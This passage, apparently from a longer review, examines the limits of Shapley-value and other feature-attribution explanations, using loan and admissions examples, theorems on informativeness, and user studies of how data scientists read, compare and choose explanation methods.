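| Features present | Loan rule | Copy built from Shapley values | Copy built from single removals |
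|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Collateral or guarantor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Income and one of the two | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Collateral and guarantor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The copy built from single removals is completely wrong for an applicant with income alone and right in every other case. The Shapley copy is right only for the empty and complete applications, but it is never off by more than 2/3. Even the best additive copy is off by 1/3 for some coalition.

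*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) generalises this observation. The eight methods in its framework differ in the neighbourhood where they approximate the original model and in how they measure the error. Let d be the largest error of the best possible simple model. By the paper's "no free lunch" theorem, any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a largest error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. In the loan example, d is 1/3.

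The proof uses the fact that every simple model is wrong by at least d somewhere, so it fails on any neighbourhood that contains that point. This rules out a universally best explanation for any model that is not simple, but the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be one that nobody cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their own result is stricter, because the failure occurs around the input the user asked about.

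Han and colleagues also advise choosing a method that recovers the original model when that model is already simple. For continuous data and a linear model, gradient methods such as SmoothGrad recover the weights, while KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the input value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend against using those three methods unmodified on continuous data. A pluralist would object that preferring the weight assumes the user wants to know about changes. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 5, a score of 2 shows what one more unit would add, and a score of 10 shows what the feature contributes compared with zero.

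Their experiments used data on life expectancy and home loans. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, either by setting them to zero or by adding random noise. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. KernelSHAP, LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the test used zeros, and gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it used noise. The digit experiment by Covert and colleagues showed the same pattern. The theorem guarantees only that each explanation fails on some neighbourhood, so it takes experiments to find out which methods do best on which test.

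### Measuring what the average leaves out

The four researchers who published the 2020 critique of Shapley explanations later proposed a way to warn users when an average hides a lot. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, open with an admissions model that uses only gender and department:

$$f(g, d) = g + d - 2gd$$

Suppose a model scores applicants with f = g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for department 1 and −1 for department 2. The model admits an applicant if f is above 0. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. Yet if all four combinations of gender and department are equally common, the woman's Shapley values for gender and department are both 0. Gender contributes 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, and the Shapley value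 is the average of the two. The same is true of department.

Looking at more people helps in this case. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners typically average the absolute scores of each feature over a dataset and discard features with small averages. Gender has scores of 0, 0, 2 and −2 for the four kinds of applicant, so its average absolute score is 1 and they would keep it. But the rejected woman's explanation still shows no effect of gender.

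A Shapley residual measures how much a feature's contributions vary between coalitions. For feature i, Kumar and colleagues write

$$\nabla_i u = \nabla u_i + r_i$$

The left-hand side lists the change in u for every step that adds one feature to a coalition, with the change set to 0 when the added feature is not i. The term $u_i$ is the value function whose changes are closest to that list in the least-squares sense. The value of $u_i$ for the full coalition is the Shapley value of i. The residual $r_i$ is zero only if i adds the same amount to every coalition.

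With two features, the size of a feature's residual is half the difference between what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. For gender in the admissions example this is 1, which is a reason not to trust the score of 0. Residuals also distinguish the two loan models, since they are zero for every feature of the points model and above zero for every feature of the loan rule.

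Kumar and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour, taken from sensor data, to predict whether someone is in an office. The table shows the model's values for one case, with a light level of 320 at hour 10.

| Known to the model | Average predicted chance that the office is occupied |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Light | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.01 |

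Light raises the prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. Its Shapley value is −0.04, which makes light look unimportant, but its residual is 0.20.

A user cannot tell from a high residual alone what caused it. Under marginal removal it comes from interactions in the model, but under conditional removal correlated inputs can produce one even if the model is additive. For the model $x_1 + 3x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a correlation of α between them, both conditional residuals are 2α.

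A low residual is no guarantee either, because residuals detect only what is lost by averaging over coalitions. In the one-feature example, the feature has a single marginal contribution, so its residual is always zero, whether the output rises, falls or stays flat. Computing residuals also requires the value of every coalition, which in practice limits their use to 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions when shown residuals.

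### What the user already knows about the model

All these ambiguities shrink if the user already knows something about the model. For example, if the one-feature model is linear, a single score at an input other than the average reveals its slope. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. The user starts with a class of models that might have produced the prediction, keeps those that agree with it, and then keeps only those that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the class less complex.

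Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well the class can fit random labels at n randomly chosen points. An explanation that rules out a few models therefore does not narrow down the model's behaviour if the remaining ones can still produce any output at other inputs.

For SHAP with marginal removal, the answer depends on the class:

| What the user knows about the model | Are the SHAP scores informative? |
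|---|---|
| It is a decision tree of any depth | No |
| It adds up one tree of any depth per feature | No |
| It is a decision tree with a known maximum depth | Yes, for large enough n |

The proof for deep trees uses the fact that an input's scores depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep tree can isolate other points in tiny regions and give them any labels without changing the scores.

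The result for additive models is more surprising, because they are the best case for SHAP. Each feature's score is exactly the value of its own function at this input minus that function's average. But the score describes only one point on the function's curve, and if the curve can take any shape, a user can't infer anything about the rest of it from that point. The three rows of the one-feature table are a small example of this.

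Correlated features further limit what a user can infer from a Shapley value. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal and a class of models whose average output is 0. Marginal removal also evaluates the model on pairs of unequal values, which never occur, so a model can have any scores without changing its predictions on real inputs. Conditional removal gives each feature half of the prediction in this example, so the user learns nothing new from the scores.

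These theorems concern exact scores, so better software cannot get around them, but they are easy to overinterpret. Every tree built in practice has a finite depth, so its scores are formally informative once the user knows a limit on that depth. But the proof uses at least $2^K$ points for trees of depth K, which is more than a billion for a depth of 30. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition shows only whether an explanation carries information, not how much. An explanation that meets the definition can be almost useless, and one that fails it can still correctly describe the average contributions to a single prediction.

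They nevertheless find it hard to imagine that methods like SHAP would be appropriate for auditing or for the European Union's AI Act unless a developer also vouches for the simplicity of the model or the stability of its explanations around the input. The proofs support the demand for extra information, but the definition doesn't determine how much a regulator needs.

Some explanations are informative without such promises because they describe the model's decisions across a whole region of inputs. One is a rule such as "income above $60,000 and no missed payments", with a guarantee that every application satisfying it gets the same decision. Another is the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which guarantees that any smaller change would leave the decision the same. Both are informative even for trees of unlimited depth. In practice, though, programs that search for the smallest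 change usually return the first suitable one they find nearby. Without the guarantee that no smaller change would work, the explanation is again uninformative for large classes of models.

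## Whether Users Can Choose and Check a Method in Practice

Pluralism about attribution methods depends on someone matching each question to a method. In a company, that is usually a data scientist, who runs the method and passes the scores on to a manager, a regulator or a customer. The data scientist has to choose a method whose scores bear on the decision at hand, notice when they don't, and read the scores correctly. Most user studies give participants a method and test only whether they read its scores correctly.

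### Reading SHAP's output

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model, its data and an explanation tool, and watched them work. The model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature that people can inspect directly.

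The researchers had planted faults in the data. They changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. They also included education twice, as a category and as a number, which splits the credit for it between two columns. Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age and three noticed the duplicate. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems tested, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a separate check on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!", but the check was bound to agree because it used the same faulty data.

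Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, again with one of the two tools each. All of them had access to a tutorial that explained the charts. Asked what the score axis meant in the explanation of a single prediction, they answered as follows:

| Description of the score | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
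| Wrong | 54.6% |

These figures pool the users of both tools. SHAP users did worse than the others on multiple-choice questions about the charts.

The researchers swapped the feature names for about half of the participants, so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated the model above the midpoint for readiness. Kaur and colleagues assigned the tools at random, so the study cannot show how people choose between methods, but it does show that a written explanation of a score may do little to help the people who receive it.

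The newest study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), suggests that experienced users still make mistakes, but different ones from novices. It gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP and a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. On ten questions about the model, the novices scored 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. This gap could easily be due to chance, because there were few participants and their scores varied widely. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

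The novices studied every chart closely and treated SHAP as the truth about the model. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, while another said, based on a chart, that women were. The experts skimmed the charts and trusted them less, partly because they could not work out how SHAP calculated the values. One asked whether a score of −0.86 was a slope. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model.

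Some experts did choose a method, because the study let them write their own code. One said he would rather plot the age distribution than look at SHAP values, since a simpler method sometimes answers the question more directly. Pluralists have this kind of matching between method and question in mind, and it led him away from attribution altogether. But the participants were all aged 21 to 30, and Naqvi and colleagues classed them as experts mainly by their scores on an AI literacy test, so experienced model auditors may behave differently.

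### What people do when methods disagree

Data scientists often run several methods on the same prediction and then have to decide which result to trust. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The data scientists looked for differences in the top features, the order of the features, and the signs of their attributions.

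Nearly all of them ignored differences in the scores themselves because they thought scores from different methods couldn't be compared. They reasoned that LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP values add up to the probability of the predicted class. They were wrong about SHAP, whose values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. This is a difference in probabilities only if the software explains probabilities.

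Krishna and colleagues measured how much six methods disagreed on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants using seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same word the same rank for less than 10% of the top 11 words.

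The size of the disagreement depends on the measure and on the unit being scored. One measure on COMPAS was the share of top-five features that two methods have in common. Any two sets of five drawn from seven features overlap by at least three, so this share can't fall below 60%. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

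The pattern on the tabular data fits the pluralist account well. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. In a linear model, the first pair returns the weights and the second returns each weight times the input value, so the two pairs can rank the same features in opposite orders. With weights of 3 and 1 and input values of 1 and 5, the scores are 3 and 1 for the first pair but 3 and 5 for the second. Krishna and colleagues' figures do not separate cases like this from errors, so we cannot tell from them how often one of the methods was wrong.

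A second group of 25 people, about half of them from universities, then saw pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They could also answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time, presumably counting only the pairs that included each method. Krishna and colleagues sorted the reasons into three main groups:

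| Reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has better theory behind it, or is newer | 33% |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% |

None of these reasons concerns the purpose of the explanation. Choosing by intuition is especially risky in an audit. If a model relies on race and only one of two explanations reveals this, a user who finds it implausible will pick the other explanation.

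The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb for resolving disagreements or no way of resolving them. It comes from only the 14 people who said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five didn't know what to do, and two would use a metric of how faithfully an explanation reflects the model.

Krishna and colleagues asked people which explanation they would rely on but didn't specify a purpose. A pluralist would have to answer "it depends" every time. The study shows that practitioners rarely bring a purpose to the choice, but not whether they would choose well if given one. Four years later, a smaller survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that convenience and popularity were the most common reasons for choosing a method, which also suggests that purpose rarely guides the choice.

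*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, which would let users avoid choosing between them. This could help if the training produces a simpler model, for which several questions have the same answer. But agreement does not show that any of the methods answers the user's question.

### Lawyers judge three explanations of a loan

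A bank's customer cannot choose which method the bank uses, and the law gives the bank little guidance. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain fully automated decisions, and a recital, part of its introductory text, mentions a right to an explanation. Neither specifies what the explanation must contain.

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of a fictional bank's credit decisions. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts saw SHAP scores, examples of similar applicants who would get a different result, and rules that stated the conditions for the decision and for its opposite. In the questionnaire, they answered as the bank's legal adviser, with an ordinary customer as the intended reader.

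The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not identify any of the methods as compliant. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. To contest a refusal, an applicant may need to show that the bank had the wrong income on file or had no good reason to consider some piece of information, and a SHAP score of −0.2 for income does not help them show either.

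The researchers chose the three methods, so the lawyers did not have to, and the sample was too small to represent legal opinion. But the lawyers' standard was whether a decision could be contested, which is a demanding question because no removal rule defines a quantity that measures it. The study also discusses the conflict of interest between bank and customer. It assumed that the bank gave honest explanations voluntarily, but a less scrupulous bank could choose the method or comparison group that made its decision look best.

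### Settings that choose the question

A user who never thinks about removal rules still applies one, because the software needs some value or average for each absent feature. TreeSHAP, for example, has one version that uses marginal removal and another that follows the branches of the trees, and the two can produce different attributions for the same model.

Take the earlier example in which two inputs match 90% of the time and the model outputs $x_1$. A decision tree can compute this with a single split on $x_1$. It can also split on $x_2$ first and then on $x_1$ in both branches, which gives the same output for every input. The scores below are for the input (1, 1), with $x_1$ first:

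| Tree | Marginal removal | Following the branches |
|---|---|---|
| Splits on $x_1$ only | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Splits on $x_2$, then on $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 |

In the second tree, following the branch for $x_2 = 1$ leads to a part of the data where $x_1$ is 1 in 90% of cases, so $x_2$ gets credit, as it does under conditional removal, whereas in the first tree it gets none. Random forests can contain both kinds of tree because they consider only a random selection of features at each split. The branch-following version therefore answers a question that depends partly on how the trees happened to grow, which few users would choose deliberately.

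*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that users report the marginal version by default and discuss a conditional one when columns are structurally connected, such as monthly and annual income. This recommendation does not describe how any particular release of the software behaves. Settings can differ between releases and between tools within one package, so a report that states only "we used SHAP" does not identify the removal rule.

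It also leaves out the output scale. The expert who wondered whether −0.86 was a slope could have read it in at least three ways. On the probability scale, it would mean the feature lowered a passenger's predicted chance of survival by 86 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, it would mean the feature multiplied the predicted odds of survival by about 0.42, which would take a 50% chance to about 30%. As a slope, it would be the effect of one more unit of the feature, which a Shapley value does not measure on either scale. One SHAP user in Kaur and colleagues' study guessed that log-odds might be easier to judge than predictions, and accepted them because the tool was popular.

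### Why a benchmark cannot make the choice

The two people in Krishna and colleagues' study who proposed a metric had the most promising idea, because users wouldn't have to rely on taste if a metric could rank the methods. But many such metrics delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops, so they need a removal rule of their own.

In the test on handwritten digits by Covert and colleagues, the metric's rule for removing features determined which method scored best. Shapley explanations based on zeros did better when the metric also used zeros, and those based on a surrogate model did better when the metric used the surrogate. A user who picks a method by its score is therefore relying on the removal rule that the metric's designer chose.

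A metric called ROAR retrains the model after each deletion, which changes the question again, as it does for LOCO. On the form that asks for both monthly and annual income, an explanation that ranks the annual column first does well if the test scrambles that column but badly if the test retrains the model without it.

Another approach is to choose a use that people care about and measure how well explanations serve it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether an explanation of one of a language model's answers helps to predict its answer to another question. They asked three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages. They then gave a larger model, the judge, the passage, a question and the small model's answer, and had it predict the small model's answer to another question about the same passage. The judge did this with and without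 an explanation of the first answer, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

Some of the explanations were attributions, which the researchers computed by altering parts of the passage and put into words. Others were rationales that the small models wrote themselves. The table shows how much each kind raised the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range over the three models:

| Explanation shown to the judge | Gain in percentage points |
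|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The first two rows use the same attribution method and differ only in what counts as a feature. That choice determined whether there was a clear benefit or none, and smoother wording did not help.

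Step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy the most, but much of the information it gave the judge was about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, so the judge could tell that a question about its founding date has no answer. A careful reader of the passage would have known this without an explanation of any model.

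Hong and Roth also ran a second test, training a small model to imitate the answers with or without explanations. For the attributions, the results correlated weakly or even negatively with those of the first test. So the choice of test can change which explanation looks best, even when the purpose is always to predict a model's behaviour. No people took part in either test, and it is unclear how closely the judge's gains match what a person would learn.

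Benchmarks can still help a user who has already chosen a removal rule, a model behaviour and a summary rule. They can show which software estimates the resulting quantity most accurately, but not whether that quantity was the right one to estimate.

### A checklist applied to one claim

Since settings and metrics both hide choices, one remedy is to make people write the choices down. Sarpong and Commey, who wrote *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published a reporting checklist with ten items in July 2026. Suppose the bank tells the successful applicant from the loan example, "Your income mattered four times as much as your guarantor." The claim comes from the Shapley values of 2/3 and 1/6. With the checklist, the bank would also have to report the following:

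| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The approval rule. The output is the decision, 1 or 0. |
| 2. Features and display | Income, collateral and guarantor, as three separate entries with signed scores |
| 3. Reference | An applicant with none of the three |
| 4. Removal rule | Absent entries become 0 |
| 5. Coalitions | All eight, with Shapley weights |
| 6. Properties | The scores add up to the change from refusal to approval. They do not give the effect of changing one entry. |
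| 7. Approximation | None. The scores are exact. |
| 8. Sanity check | For a rule that ignores income, income scores 0 |
| 9. Faithfulness | Setting income to 0 reverses the decision. Setting the guarantor to 0 does not. |
| 10. Known failures | The scores depend on the reference and on how the form divides up security, and they hide interactions |

This lets anyone recompute the scores without guessing the removal rule or the scale. The bank's sentence also needs more words: compared with an applicant who has nothing to offer, and averaged over every order in which the three entries could be added, income accounts for 2/3 of the change from refusal to approval and the guarantor for 1/6.

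The entries for features and reference record decisions the bank could have made differently. Merging collateral and guarantor would change "four times as much" to "as much", and comparing the applicant with people who also had sufficient income would give income no credit. The checklist lets a reader see these decisions and object to them, but it has no rule for which decision is right.

The tests in the table are also weaker than they look. Income's score responds to the model, as the sanity check requires, but the points model from earlier has the same scores as the approval rule, so it would pass too. The faithfulness test sets removed entries to zero, as the explanation does. It supports ranking income above the guarantor, but not the factor of four between their scores, because removing income alone changes the output by 1 and removing the guarantor alone changes it by 0.

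The larger gap is that none of the ten items, as listed, is for recording what the reader wants to know. The first three are grouped under specifying the question, but they cover the output, the features and the reference. A bank could complete all ten for an applicant who only wanted to know whether she could drop her guarantor next time. She could, because she also has collateral, but she would have to find this in the entry on faithfulness, while the document's headline gives the guarantor a score of 1/6.

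The checklist is probably most useful to auditors and other researchers, who can rerun the calculation. It comes from a literature survey, without a user study to show that it leads to better decisions. Most participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey could not say what the scores meant even with a tutorial, so a longer technical statement is unlikely to help an ordinary customer much.

Sarpong and Commey also give a procedure for disagreements between methods. The user first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their removal rules and baselines, and then checks how accurate each estimate is. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if none of these checks explains it. A difference between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients would be explained at the second step, because only Integrated Gradients has a baseline. The user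 then doesn't need to work out which method is wrong, but still has to decide which of the two answers to act on.

### Starting from the question

Other remedies begin with what the user wants to know. State and colleagues chose their methods using a table that Liao and Varshney published in 2021, which was developed from interviews with people who design explanations. Each row lists ways to answer one question. For example, the options for explaining how a model works overall include describing the impact of its features, giving rules or giving a decision tree. The table narrows the choice to a few kinds of explanation, but someone who chooses feature impact still has to pick a removal rule. Duey's questions about the model and the world are more helpful for that choice.

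Some questions can be answered without an attribution method. For example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who has sufficient income but no collateral or guarantor, and she asks what would have changed the decision. With a baseline of zeros, the model outputs a refusal for every coalition of her features, so all three of her Shapley values are 0. Rerunning the model once with a guarantor added and once with collateral added gives an approval each time. These two runs fully answer her question, and the SHAP scores, though correct, don't help answer it.

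It is harder for a bank to find out whether its model relies on marital status, which the model could infer from other columns. The bank can first test an attribution method on models for which it already knows the answer. It could alter its data so that marital status predicts default, train one model on that data and another on data where marital status predicts nothing, and see whether it can tell the two models apart by their scores. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment used this design, and the five attribution methods they tested largely failed.

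The people who will read the scores should take the same test. Most of Kaur and colleagues' participants did not question a spike at age 38 in the charts their tools showed them. If the bank's analysts can't tell from the charts which model relies on marital status, the method is no use to them for this purpose, however precisely its scores are defined. The test requires the bank's training data and the ability to retrain the model, so a customer or an outside auditor can run it only with the bank's help.
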